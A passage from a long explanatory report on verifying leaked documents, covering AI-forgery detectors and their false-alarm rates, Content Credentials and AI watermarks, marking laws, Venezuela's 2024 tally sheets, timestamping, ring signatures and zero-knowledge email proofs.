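Other tests of newer models are less informative about small edits. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) tested detectors on images from GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. (An MLLM, or multimodal large language model, is an AI system that handles both text and images.) Four recent detectors that had scored between 91% and 98% on older tests scored between 57% and 83%. The researchers' own detector, SAP-DSP, reached 88% on documents, tables and web pages, but they had trained it on half of the same collection,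 so it had already learned from both generators. The test also contained only 157 real pages of this kind. The collection includes local edits, but there is no separate score for them.

Another test did consist entirely of small edits. According to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn*, researchers used GPT Image 2 to change totals, dates and transaction numbers in more than 3,000 receipts and forms. Two leading forensic tools, TruFor and DocTamper's detector, scored 0.599 and 0.585, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Human participants identified 50.1% correctly. GPT Image 2 itself classified nearly 85% of the fakes as genuine, and more detailed instructions made it worse. Scam AI, which published the forgeries, sells detectors, so it benefits if people think existing tools are weak. But its results agree with those of Fu's team, which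 works at a university and the search company Baidu.

Developers have begun to check what a page says as well as how it looks. *DocShield* (Zeng, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to check sums, dates and contradictions alongside visual traces. In one example, a baseball card gives a batting average of .381 for a player with 135 hits in 480 attempts, when the correct figure is .281. Better image generation doesn't weaken this kind of check, but it works only if the forger leaves such errors. The person who rewrote David Satter's report adjusted its dates and totals to fit the longer list of articles.

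### Six true hits among 505 flags

Suppose a newsroom runs DDA, with the threshold that Fu's team used, on a leak of 10,000 page images, ten of them forged. At a catch rate of 59%, the detector flags about six of the forgeries. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it also flags about 500 of the 9,990 genuine pages. Of the roughly 505 flagged pages, about one in 86 is forged, and about four forgeries go undetected.

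The other tools give different mixtures. These figures assume that the leak resembles each tool's test, which is generous because the tests contained mostly or entirely pages that AI had generated whole.

| Tool | Fakes caught | False alarm rate | Pages flagged | Forgeries among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDA | 59% | 5% | 505 | 6 |
| SAP-DSP (GPT Image 2 pages) | 81% | 5.1% | 518 | 8 |
| GAPL | 76% | 17.5% | 1,756 | 8 |
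| GPT-5.4 | 37.8% | 2.6% | 264 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.9% | 1.2% | 125 | 5 |
| DFFreq | 32.5% | 0.4% | 43 | 3 |

When forgeries are this rare, the false alarm rate matters more than the catch rate. SAP-DSP catches more fakes than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but a reporter using it would have to examine four times as many pages. For half of DDA's flags to be correct, it could raise no more than one false alarm in about 1,700 genuine pages. The September test had 545 genuine documents, too few to measure a rate that low.

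When forgeries are rare, a flag is weak evidence against a single page. If one page in a thousand is forged, a flag from DDA raises the chance that a given page is forged from 0.1% to 1.2%. A flag means more when there is already a reason to doubt the page. If a reporter thinks a page has a one in ten chance of being forged, perhaps because the sender denies writing it, a flag raises that chance to 57% and a pass lowers it to just under 5%.

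Detectors are still useful for deciding what to check first. A random sample of 505 pages would contain half a forgery on average, while the 505 pages that DDA flags contain about six. Checking all the flagged pages at five minutes each would take 42 hours, which a small team could manage in a week. Reporters can start with the highest scores and stop when they run out of time. They still need a reference copy, a signature or a call to the other party to settle each case.

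Publishing a detector's flags would be a mistake. If a series of articles rests on 50 genuine documents, a tool with a 5% false alarm rate can be expected to flag two or three of them, and the chance that it flags none is 8%. Anyone embarrassed by a genuine document could also try detectors until one flagged it, then cite the result. This would add apparent technical support to the liar's dividend, the advantage people gain by dismissing real evidence as fake. A newsroom that had relied on detectors would find it hard to object.

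### Files with no image to analyse

All of these tools examine pixels, but the pixels of much leaked material hold no useful evidence of forgery. The body of an email is plain text, and so are the rows of the Clearstream lists. If somebody changes a word in a report and exports it again as a PDF, the software redraws every letter, so the changed word looks the same as the rest. No improvement in image forensics would reveal the change.

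In October, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested people on AI-edited financial documents for *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* They started with 47 genuine bank statements, payslips and tax forms belonging to one of the researchers. AI agents rewrote the names, addresses and account numbers inside the PDFs but left the amounts, dates, fonts and layout unchanged, producing 134 forged files for three invented loan applicants. Three experienced loan reviewers each received one applicant's papers and were not told that anything was false. They returned 132 judgements.

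In 14 of the 132 cases (10.6%), a reviewer gave a reason that pointed to a real edit. All 14 concerned mismatched numbers, such as an account number that differed between two parts of a statement. Reviewers also complained about cropped-looking transactions and uneven backgrounds, but the genuine statements had the same features. The study, also from Scam AI, is small and included no unaltered files, so it can't show how often the reviewers would have suspected genuine ones.

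The agents had left more mistakes than the reviewers found. Ren and colleagues knew of conflicting numbers in 101 of the 132 files and had deliberately left them in. Reviewers noticed the conflict in 9 of the 23 cases where it was inside one file, and in 5 of the 78 where they had to compare two files. Software is much better than a tired reader at this kind of comparison, and a program that listed every account number, date and total in a cache and reported the disagreements would have found many of these conflicts. It would also report honest errors, and it would find less if the forger were more careful. For the 31 files in which the researchers' own checks found no conflict, no reviewer gave a reason that pointed to the forgery.

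## Content Credentials and watermarks

GAPL, DDA and the other detectors in those tests look for traces that AI models leave by accident. AI companies and camera makers can also mark files on purpose. A Content Credential is a signed record, attached to a file, of where the file came from and how software has changed it. A watermark is a signal hidden in the picture, sound or wording. A camera or an office can sign the files it produces, so a Content Credential can help show that a file is genuine. AI companies put watermarks in their models' output, so a watermark in a supposed scan of an old memo is evidence against it.

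### How a Content Credential works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group with OpenAI on its steering committee, publishes the standard for these records. C2PA's *Content Credentials* describes the design of the record, called a manifest. The program that makes or edits a file first writes a list of statements, such as the time, its own name and the changes it made. One statement ties the record to that file alone by including a hash of the file, much like the hash in an email signature.

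The program then hashes each statement, puts the hashes into a list and signs the list with its secret key. Anyone with the file can repeat the calculations. If somebody changes one digit in a signed budget, the budget no longer matches its hash. If they also replace the hash in the record, that statement no longer matches the signed list, and if they correct the list, the signature fails. When a second program that follows the standard edits the file, it adds its own manifest and can keep the first, so a photograph's record can run from the camera to the newspaper's website.

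Anyone can create a signing certificate in a ministry's name, so a checker compares the signer with a list of trusted ones, much as a web browser does before it shows a padlock. A valid signature from an unlisted signer shows only that the file has not changed since somebody signed it. A sample result in OpenAI's developer guide marks an image's credential "trusted" and gives the issuer, the model and the time of generation to the second.

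The record is easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, changes of format and screenshots among the causes. Most genuine documents have no record, so a forger can usually leave it out without raising suspicion and doesn't need to break the cryptography. A missing record is suspicious only if the supposed issuer is known to sign everything and the file came directly from that issuer.

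The standard covers documents as well as photographs. C2PA's *Content Authenticity for PDF* (2021) explained how to store a manifest inside a PDF as an embedded file. Version 2.4 of the standard has three methods for text. Plain text carries the manifest as invisible characters that survive copying and pasting, structured text carries it in a comment or header block, and web pages carry it in their code or link to it. PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes a software library that implements these methods. C2PA also lets an organisation keep the manifest on a server, apart from the file.

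AI companies don't yet add credentials to every type of file. OpenAI's help page lists them for images only. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives .png, .jpg and .svg as examples of files that get them. An AI agent that edits a PDF, as the ones in Ren and colleagues' study did, might therefore leave no credential.

### Nikon's withdrawn certificates

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released new software for its Z6III camera that let it sign photographs under the C2PA standard. Owners applied through Nikon's online service and loaded a certificate onto the camera. Eight days later Nikon confirmed a fault in the function, according to a customer notice reprinted in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*. Nikon also suspended the service.

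A photographer known as Horshack found that a Nikon camera's multiple-exposure feature could make it sign pictures it had not taken. A later demonstration produced a signed, exact copy of an AI-generated image. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that Nikon then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued.

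Revoking the certificates did not immediately stop the false signatures. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) pointed out that owners who kept their cameras disconnected from Nikon's service still had their certificates and could keep signing. Online checkers also kept accepting pictures signed with revoked certificates, although C2PA's software includes code that looks for revocation. A checker that does look for it will reject genuine photographs along with false ones, because Nikon revoked all the certificates together.

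The cryptography worked throughout. The camera used its valid key to sign a picture it should not have signed, just as a mail server would sign a message from a thief who had logged in to somebody's account. A reporter with a signed photograph of a document therefore has to find out what that model of camera was known to sign, and when.

Even a camera that signs pictures correctly will sign a photograph of a forged page. Its signature can still be useful inside a newsroom. In May, Canon (2026) began offering news organisations a system that issues certificates, adds trusted timestamps and checks the history of pictures from two of its cameras. A reporter who photographs a source's papers with one of these cameras could later show that the newsroom hadn't altered the pictures, but not that the papers were genuine when the source brought them.

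### A signal in the pixels or the words

SynthID, which Google DeepMind developed, is the most widely used watermark. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Google says SynthID has marked more than 100 billion images and videos. In an image, the watermark is a change to the pixels that is too faint for people to see. Unlike a Content Credential, it can survive a screenshot, but it contains much less information. OpenAI added SynthID to its images in May 2026 and now uses both methods.

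Google warned in *We’re bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) that some AI edits to photographs may be too small for SynthID to mark or detect, such as a change to the colour of a small flower in the background. A changed date on a page is about the same size. But if the model redraws the whole page to make the change, the mark could cover all of it. Watermarks may therefore work best on fully redrawn pages, which image forensics handles worst.

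A text watermark is a pattern of word choices. In a simplified version, a secret key combined with the previous word divides the possible next words into two equal groups at each step, and the model picks from the first group whenever the meaning allows. A person who doesn't know the key will pick from the first group about half the time, or about 100 times in 200 words, usually give or take 7. The odds of a 200-word passage reaching 130 by chance are less than one in 50,000.

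Real systems are subtler. Newer Claude models use a version of SynthID's text method. Anthropic explains that the key and the last few words replace the random number that would otherwise decide between words such as "overcast" and "grey". Over many sentences the model favours neither word, but anyone with the key can test whether the sequence of choices fits the key.

Suppose a forger asks a model to change one figure in a 200-word memo that a person wrote. In the toy version, the count goes from about 100 to at most 101, a change no detector could notice. Anthropic describes the same limit in proofreading, where the corrections may be too few for a detector to pick up. Names, sums and dates are also the worst places for a watermark, because the model has no freedom in choosing them. The changes to the Pentagon slide and the Open Society Foundations' budget were all of this kind.

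Detecting a text watermark requires long passages of the model's own words. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, gives detection rates for textGrain, the watermark that OpenAI introduced in October. In writing about psychology, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of passages of roughly 150 words and 95% of passages twice as long. The detection rate was much lower for mathematics.

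The fall to 17% in Rijo's title is steep even though three quarters of the words are still the model's, because textGrain ties each choice to the four tokens, or pieces of words, before it. If a quarter of the tokens change at random, a choice is still readable only if it and the four before it are all intact, a chance of 0.75⁵, or about 24%. An office colleague's ordinary rewriting could cause this much damage with no intent to hide anything.

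### What the checkers' answers mean

OpenAI's public checker looks for credentials and SynthID in images, and for SynthID in audio. Google offers a check in its Gemini app and announced in 2026 that it would add checks for both credentials and SynthID to Search and Chrome. Many users are likely to read too much into the results.

| Answer | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
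| Trusted credential from an AI company | The company's software made or exported the file | How much of the content the user supplied |
| Trusted credential from a camera | A certified camera signed the picture | Whether the thing it photographed was genuine |
| Watermark found | A tool that uses the mark very probably processed the file | Which part it changed, and why |
| Credential does not match | The file or its record changed after signing | Whether anybody meant to deceive |
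| Nothing found | Nothing | Whether AI made the file, and whether it is genuine |

The result most open to misuse is a failure to find any mark. OpenAI's checker gives no conclusion in that case, because the file may predate the marks, come from an unsupported product, or have lost its marks through compression, cropping or conversion. A file made with another company's model may never have had a mark. Companies add most text watermarks while their own computers are generating the text, so people who run a downloaded model themselves may get unmarked text.

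Google's checker can also mix watermark results with an AI model's opinion of how an image looks. *You Can Now Ask Google Gemini Whether an Image is AI-Generated* (PetaPixel, 2025) describes two tests by a reporter. When the reporter uploaded a real photograph, Gemini correctly answered that Google's AI had not made it but that it could not rule out other tools. When the reporter uploaded an image from ChatGPT, which did not use SynthID at the time, Gemini found no watermark but pointed to tell-tale signs of AI in the picture. That second answer is the kind of AI opinion that missed most of the fakes in the TextFake test, so it would be misleading to quote it as though a watermark had been found.

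A detected mark is strong evidence that an AI tool handled an image, but the tool may have done something harmless, such as sharpening a bad scan. Someone trying to discredit a genuine page could also run a copy through such a tool and circulate it. Earlier copies wouldn't carry the mark, so a reporter needs to test the earliest one available. MIT Technology Review's *It’s easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024) reported that researchers had found text watermarks could be removed or copied onto other text.

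AI watermarks will soon be common in genuine text documents. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press officer who uses Claude to tidy or translate a human-written release could leave an AI mark on it. The same is true of internal memos, so a mark in a memo from November 2026 may show only that an official used a chatbot. A mark in a memo dated 2019 would be very hard to explain innocently, unless the detector had raised a false alarm, because textGrain did not exist then.

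### False alarms in text watermarks

Watermarks are supposed to have a known false alarm rate, often 1%, unlike the detectors in the previous section. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested ten schemes in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* and found that the stated rate often does not hold.

One reason is that the advertised 1% false alarm rate can be an average over all the secret keys a company might have chosen. Suppose the detector never flags human writing with nine keys in ten, but flags 10% of it with the tenth. The average is 1%, but a company uses one key for everything, and if it picked the tenth, its detector would be wrong ten times as often as advertised. Dao and colleagues tested 1,000 keys per scheme on up to 10,000 texts or images from each collection. In their reconstruction of textGrain, up to 4.5% of keys had a false alarm rate above 1.5%, depending on the collection.

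SynthID's text detector has a different weakness. There is no formula for the right threshold, so it has to be set by running the detector on a sample of unmarked text. Dao and colleagues set it using ordinary web pages. The detector kept false positives to 1% on other pages from the same collection, but on computer code it flagged more than a third of the unmarked samples, averaged across keys. It worked on about half of all the text collections and failed with every key on the rest. It also did worse when the sample and the tested text came from different years.

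They could not confirm that Google and Anthropic use this version of the detector, and they did not test SynthID for images. But a threshold based on web pages is risky to use on a leak, which may hold ledgers, forms, legal boilerplate and fifteen years of email. The newsroom cannot know in advance which of these the detector handles badly.

For schemes that have a formula, Dao and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold of 0.0025% where the target is 1%. On 10,000 genuine emails, a detector would raise about 100 false alarms at the ordinary 1% threshold and an expected 0.25, averaged over keys, at the stricter one. The reconstructed textGrain lost almost no detection ability on passages of 1,000 tokens, but detection is worse on short passages, and most emails are short.

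Few reporters can run such a test yet. OpenAI limits its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false alarms. In August, Anthropic was still working out how to offer a detector. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

### When the record identifies the source

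None of the reports, budgets and slides in the leaks described so far came with its issuer's signature. Only emails were signed, because mail servers do this automatically. Even if an office signed its documents, the signatures would often be lost, since leakers photograph screens, print pages and re-save files. Hackers who copy files directly from a server are the most likely to deliver signed files intact.

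An employee who leaks a document may be safer if it has lost its provenance record. The NSA used its printing logs to find Reality Winner, and a record of the program and the exact second of export would let an employer search its logs in the same way, even if the record named nobody. Anthropic says that its credentials and watermarks contain nothing that identifies a user. That may well be true, but it would not prevent such a search.

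Text records add a new risk for sources. If an office attaches them to plain text as invisible characters, an employee who pastes two paragraphs of a memo into a message may paste the record too, and a newsroom that publishes the paragraphs as received would then publish the record. Checking a record can also expose the source. If the office keeps its records on its own server, a reporter's software has to contact that server to fetch one, and the office may notice that someone outside is verifying a memo that only a few people received.

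The standard allows redaction. A later program can delete an entry from an earlier record, such as a photographer's name, and the earlier signature still verifies because it covers the list of hashes, not the entries themselves. Somebody could test a suspected name by hashing it and comparing the result with the remaining hash, so the standard lets signers mix random data into each entry before hashing. C2PA's guidance says the deletion goes into an "update manifest", a further signed record that leaves the file itself unchanged.

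This suits a news agency that wants to protect a photographer. It is much less useful to a leaker, who would have to sign the update with a certificate and would leave a visible gap. Stripping out the whole record is safer, but it removes the proof that the document is genuine. A newsroom can avoid this trade-off by keeping the original file private, checking it offline, and publishing a clean copy.

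By 2019, before C2PA existed, WITNESS, a human rights group that helps people film abuses, had warned that provenance records can expose the people who make them, and that those who can't safely attach one may not be believed. An anonymous whistleblower is in that position. If readers come to expect a signature on every real document, an unsigned leak will be easier to dismiss, and the liar's dividend will grow.

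### The marking laws

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that machines can detect. After the EU amended the act in July, systems that reached the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately, and older ones by 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Anthropic and around 190 others signed a code of practice on how to comply. Anthropic marks text worldwide, while OpenAI does so by default only for eligible users in the EU.

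Whether the duty applies to a small edit depends on an exception in the same paragraph for AI that assists with standard editing, or that does not substantially alter the material the user supplied or its meaning. Correcting the spelling in a casualty report is plainly exempt. Changing 16,000 deaths to 61,000 alters only two characters, but it substantially changes the meaning, so on a natural reading the exception does not cover it. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, notes that the European Commission's guidelines describe the exclusions in more detail than the act and may narrow them.

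The law hardly matters for plain text, because a two-digit edit is too short to hold a watermark. The companies' commitments also leave out "very short text", according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. The law could do more for scanned pages, since an image model that redraws a page can mark all of it.

A separate rule in Article 50 requires people who publish AI-written text on matters of public interest to disclose that AI wrote it, unless somebody has reviewed the text and takes editorial responsibility. The rule depends on the publisher's honesty, so a forger who intends to deceive is unlikely to comply.

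CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that no US federal law requires AI output to be marked, though several states have acted. California's AI Transparency Act requires AI providers with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure into the images, video and audio they generate, and to offer a free tool for checking content. A 2025 amendment moved the Act's start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026. From 1 January 2027, the amendment also bars large online platforms from knowingly stripping standard provenance records, as far as is technically feasible.

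The Californian act does not cover text, so it would apply to a page image that AI had altered but not to a reworded email. The hidden disclosure it requires must include, where feasible, the time and a unique identifier, which would help an investigator trace a forged page to the system that made it. The same data could help an employer trace a genuine page that a whistleblower had cleaned up with an AI tool before sending it to a reporter.

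## Venezuela's tally sheets, 2024: documents that carry their own proof

Unlike most official documents, every tally sheet printed by Venezuela's voting machines carries security codes. After the presidential election of 28 July 2024, the sheets became the best evidence against the National Electoral Council (CNE), the authority that had issued them. The CNE announced that President Nicolás Maduro had beaten Edmundo González, the main opposition candidate, by 51.2% to 44.2%, but it published no results by polling station and blamed a cyberattack. The opposition then posted images of the tally sheets its witnesses had collected. The government called these records false and opened an investigation of opposition members, including González, CBS News reported.

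Each party's witnesses are entitled to copies of the tally sheets, so nobody had to steal them. But as with a leak, outsiders couldn't rely on the issuing office to confirm that the sheets were genuine, because it disowned them.

### What the machine printed

The Carter Center, a US group that the CNE had invited to observe the election, describes how the tally sheets are produced in *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025). When the polls close, poll workers and party witnesses sign with a finger on the voting machine's touchscreen. The machine then prints a slip on security paper with the results and images of those signatures. The top of the slip has a hash calculated from the machine's stored record of the votes, and the bottom has a second code, which the Carter Center calls a digital signature. A QR code repeats the results as text. According to ABC News,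 opposition campaign workers scanned the QR codes on election night to get the results immediately.

The code at the bottom is the hardest part to forge. Gerardo Prado, a computer scientist quoted by the cryptocurrency news site CriptoNoticias, says it is an HMAC, a hash calculated from the results and a secret key. Unlike a digital signature, an HMAC can be checked only with the key that made it, so an outsider with all the sheets still couldn't check their codes. Prado says only the machine has its key, but he also says the CNE can always prove a sheet valid, which means the CNE must have the keys too. This is one expert's account in the trade press, but it would explain why nobody outside the CNE reported checking the codes.

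| Feature | Could a forger make it? | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| QR code | Yes, with any numbers | Anyone with a phone |
| Signature images | Yes, by copying | The people who signed |
| Security paper | With difficulty | Anyone holding the original |
| Hash at the top | Not a correct one, without the machine's data | The CNE |
| Code at the bottom | Not a valid one, without the key | The CNE, if Prado is right |

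The paper slips offer little protection against the CNE itself, which could presumably have used its keys to issue false sheets with valid codes. Doing so would have been difficult after election night, because witnesses already had the originals.

### What outsiders checked

Several groups added up the published results. The Associated Press decoded the QR codes on almost 24,000 images (Garcia Cano, Goodman and Kastanis, *AP review*, 2024). MOE Colombia, an election-monitoring group, covered 21,952 sheets in its *Review of tally sheets and electoral documents* (2024) because its software couldn't read the rest. The Carter Center used the opposition's transcribed results, after comparing those for 100 randomly chosen sheets with the photographs and finding no discrepancies. Dorothy Kronick, a political scientist at Berkeley, used a slightly larger set that the campaign released later for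 *On the validity of vote counts published by the Venezuelan opposition* (2024).

| Count | Tally sheets | González | Maduro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia Cano and colleagues | Almost 24,000 | 6.89 million | 3.13 million |
| MOE Colombia | 21,952 | 6.39 million | 2.89 million |
| Carter Center | 24,532 | 7.16 million | 3.24 million |
| Kronick | 25,073 | 7.30 million | 3.32 million |
| CNE, 2 August | None published | 5.33 million | 6.41 million |

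The Carter Center's set of tally sheets came from 81.7% of the country's 30,026 polling stations. The missing stations had 3,576,544 registered voters. If every one of them had voted for Maduro, he would still have lost by about 338,000 votes. MOE Colombia reached the same conclusion using the CNE's total of votes cast. MOE Colombia made a subtraction error of about 51,000 votes in Maduro's favour, so correcting it strengthens the conclusion.

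These counts agree because they use the same images. They confirm the opposition's arithmetic but not the authenticity of the sheets, which the Associated Press said it could not independently verify.

The size of the alleged fraud makes that question easier to answer than it is for a tainted leak. The published sheets show 1.83 million more votes for González than the CNE gave him nationwide, and the average sheet holds about 435 votes. Even if every forged sheet had switched all its votes from Maduro to González, the opposition would have needed to forge around 4,200 average-sized sheets, or 17% of those it published. A random sample of 20 sheets would then have had a 98% chance of including at least one forgery, so even a small sample is informative if the examiner can recognise a forgery.

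In the UN Panel of Experts' *Interim Report* (2024), four electoral specialists said that every sheet in a small sample had all the security features of the originals, and that these features together appeared very difficult to fabricate. The Carter Center examined original slips on the CNE's security paper. It also argued that the photographs varied in quality and metadata, as one would expect from tens of thousands of people using their own phones. This variation was good evidence in 2024, but software can now produce it more easily.

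After claims on social media that signatures were repeated, MOE Colombia checked at least 100 sheets and found one case of similar-looking signatures, which had different identity numbers. Maduro and his campaign manager complained that some sheets lacked signatures. The Associated Press noted that security forces and ruling-party loyalists had kept some opposition witnesses out of polling stations, which would explain some of the missing signatures.

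Maduro's party also had witnesses who were entitled to the same slips, and the CNE received a copy from every station. A few slips with different totals would have badly damaged the opposition's case. Kronick knew of no credible rival sheet by 22 August 2024, and the Carter Center's later report says that neither the CNE nor the ruling party had produced evidence for their claims. This lack of evidence means more than it usually would, because thousands of people who wanted to expose a forgery had the means to do it.

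Election-night videos of results being announced outside polling stations give another way to check the opposition's website. Caracas Chronicles' *More Evidence Backs the Election Results Published by the Venezuelan Opposition* (2024) reports that some of the announced results matched the website exactly, while others differed slightly. The website opened the day after the vote, so to fake the matches the opposition would have had to stage announcements across the country in advance.

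A genuine sheet could still misreport the votes if someone had rigged the machine. Each machine prints a paper receipt for every voter, and poll workers are supposed to open about 55% of the ballot boxes and count the receipts by hand. Eugenio Martínez, a journalist who covers Venezuelan elections, told Kronick that they probably opened closer to 30%. Several dozen opposition witnesses had photographed the hand-count forms, and all the legible ones matched the machines' sheets. The government holds the rest of the forms and has never shown one that doesn't match.

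Statistical tests are weaker evidence. *Machine Learning to Verify Maduro's Loss* (Caracas Chronicles, 2024) reports that Walter Mebane of the University of Michigan found that González may have received no fraudulent votes. Kronick warns that such tests would miss machines rigged in the same way everywhere, and that a government could fabricate results that pass them.

On 22 August 2024 the supreme court endorsed the official result, but it did not publish the method of its examination. Runrun.es' *A dos años del 28J* (2026) found that the CNE had still not released results by polling station two years after the election, although the court had ordered it to publish them. *Elías Jaua admite que “no se pudieron explicar ni argumentar” los resultados* (Diaz, 2026) reported that Jaua, a former vice-president, admitted in November 2026 that the CNE had been unable to justify its figures. Claudio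 Fermín, one of the losing candidates, still maintains that Maduro won, relying on the CNE and the court, according to La Verdad's *Claudio Fermín reitera que Maduro ganó las elecciones del 2024* (2026).

### Proof that outlasts the issuer's goodwill

Corrales and Kronick explain in *How Maduro Stole Venezuela's Vote* that Hugo Chávez, Maduro's predecessor, introduced this voting technology when he was popular and wanted to defend real victories against false claims of fraud. By 2024 the authority had the opposite interest. It cancelled three audits due after the vote, and its website went offline, but it couldn't recall the slips. An office that issues a document with proof built in can't withdraw that proof later if other people have copies they can check without its help.

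Venezuela's sheets only partly met the last condition. The copies and the paper receipts could serve as checks without the CNE, but the code at the bottom could not. If the machines had used true digital signatures, and the CNE had published the public keys before the vote, anyone could have tested all 24,000 sheets in minutes. The CNE could then have disputed the sheets only by claiming that someone had stolen its keys or rigged its machines.

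Offices can already do this with ordinary documents, because the PDF format allows digital signatures. The US Government Publishing Office, for example, signs PDFs of bills and laws. Each signed file contains the signature, a certificate naming the signer, and a record of which bytes the signature covers.

The known weaknesses of signed PDFs are mostly in the programs that display them. Software may legitimately add material after signing, such as a second person's signature, so a viewer has to decide whether an addition is harmless. In 2019 researchers at Ruhr University Bochum showed that they could make 21 of 22 PDF viewers display altered content under an apparently valid signature. Two years later they reported another family of attacks, which worked on 16 of 29 viewers, in which an attacker hides content in a document before it is signed and reveals it afterwards. Software makers have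 issued fixes, but a reporter should still open a signed leak in more than one up-to-date program and ask for the exact version that the signature covers.

A signed PDF may also last longer than its certificate. If the signing key is stolen in 2027, a forger can set a computer's clock back and sign a document dated 2024. Readers can't tell it from a real one by the signature alone, so the signer also needs an independent record of when each document was signed.

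### A hash published before the dispute

A timestamping service receives only the hash of a document, adds the date and time, and signs the two together. An internet standard for this dates from 2001, and many certificate companies offer the service. OpenTimestamps, a free alternative, records combined hashes in Bitcoin's public ledger, so users don't have to trust one company's clock. The ledger's times are accurate only to within a few hours.

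Suppose a witness has a sheet showing 300 votes for González and 120 for Maduro. A toy hash multiplies González's votes by 7 and Maduro's by 11, adds the results, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 1,009. The sum is 3,420, so the hash is 393. On Monday the witness sends 393 to the service, which signs it with Monday's date. On Friday an official publishes a sheet with the totals swapped and says the witness made up the other version on Thursday. The witness then shows the original sheet. Anyone can calculate its hash, 393, and see that the service signed that number on Monday, while the swapped totals give 104.

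The stamp proves that the witness's version existed by Monday. It doesn't prove that the machine printed it, because a witness who had invented the totals on Sunday night would have got an equally valid stamp. It also doesn't show that there was only one version, since a dishonest witness could stamp ten different sheets and later reveal whichever suited them. A witness who publishes a single hash under their own name before the dispute can't do this.

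A real hash is far too long for the official to find other totals that match it, but someone could still work out the contents of a short document from its hash. At a station with 600 voters, there are about 181,000 ways to divide the votes between two candidates and abstention, and a computer could hash them all in under a second and find the match. The witness should therefore add a long random number to the sheet before hashing it, and reveal the number along with the sheet. A hash of a whole mailbox doesn't have this problem, because nobody could guess the contents.

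Timestamps would be most useful to organisations that expect their files to be stolen. Every night, an office could hash all its files, combine the hashes in pairs repeatedly until only one remained, and timestamp that final hash. If a forged budget later appeared in a leak, the office could release its own version with a short chain of hashes linking it to the timestamped one. For a million files, the chain would have 20 hashes, and the other files would stay private. Macron's campaign could have used this method to answer questions about its nine re-saved spreadsheets. A dishonest office could timestamp false files, but it would have to do so before it knew which files the thieves would publish.

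Timestamps could make the codes on Venezuela's tally sheets usable as evidence. If a future authority published the machines' secret keys, and Prado's account is right, anyone could test the sheets. Forgers could use the published keys too, but outsiders couldn't have forged copies timestamped in August 2024, because they didn't have the keys then.

### Signing as one of a group

A signature is dangerous for a leaker because it identifies the signer. In 2001 the cryptographers Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Yael Tauman proposed a solution, the ring signature, in *How to Leak a Secret*. Their example is a cabinet member who wants to convince a journalist that a story comes from somebody in the cabinet without revealing who. The leaker needs their own secret key and the public keys of the other members, who don't have to agree or even know about it.

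In a simplified version with three ministers, Anna's public key is 33, Ben's is 55 and Carla's is 51. Anyone can lock a number for a minister by cubing it and keeping the remainder after dividing by that minister's key. Only that minister, who has the matching secret key, can unlock it. For a signature to be valid, the three locked numbers must add up to the message's hash, ignoring multiples of 33.

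Anna wants to sign a message whose hash is 16. She picks 2 for Ben, which locks to 8, and 4 for Carla, which locks to 13. Those add up to 21, so she needs 28 from her own lock, because 28 + 21 = 49, which is 33 more than 16. Her secret key is 7, so she calculates 28⁷, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 19. She publishes 19, 2 and 4. A journalist locks each number by cubing it and keeping the remainder, gets 28, 8 and 13, and confirms that the total fits. Somebody had to reverse a lock to make the sum work, but the numbers don't show whose lock it was. Real schemes use enormous keys and combine the numbers in a more secure way than addition.

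The signature proves only that somebody in the group endorsed the text. It can't prove that an attached document is genuine, and a minister could anonymously sign a false statement. Each member's public key must also be known. Programmers' keys often are, because the code-hosting site GitHub publishes the keys its users log in with, but most civil servants don't have known keys.

A large ring protects a leaker less than it seems to if they left other traces. Even if Reality Winner had signed as one of thousands of NSA staff and contractors, the agency would still have had a list of the six people who had printed the report.

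Rivest and his colleagues also described a ring signature with two members, the sender and the recipient of an email. The recipient knows that they didn't sign the message, so the sender must have. A thief who publishes the email can't prove this to anyone else, because the recipient could have made the signature. This would provide the deniability Matthew Green wanted from publishing old email keys, but it would also take away the owner's best defence against an altered copy.

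### Proving one sentence of an email

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. For a leaked email, the statement might be that the person making the proof has a message that contains a particular sentence and has a valid signature from a certain company's server. Software turns the signature check into a very large set of equations, with the full email as part of the solution, and then produces a short proof that somebody knows a solution. The checker needs the proof, the quoted sentence and the company's public key, but not the recipient's name or the rest of the message.

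ZK Email, an open-source project, has working software for this. An employee could use it to prove that they had received an all-staff message, and therefore worked at the company, without revealing which of 5,000 recipients they were. Google also added zero-knowledge proofs to its Wallet app in 2025, so that people can prove their age without giving a date of birth.

The email proof depends on the original DKIM signature, so it fails for printed or forwarded copies and would become useless if the provider published its old secret keys. It also allows misleading quotation, because a proof that an email contains "approve the payment" would be valid even if the hidden words before it were "do not". A reporter should therefore insist on seeing whole paragraphs. The proof can't protect the source if the quoted words are unique to one copy. An employer who suspects a leak can send each person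 a slightly different text, much as intelligence contacts planted misspelled names in the Clearstream affair.

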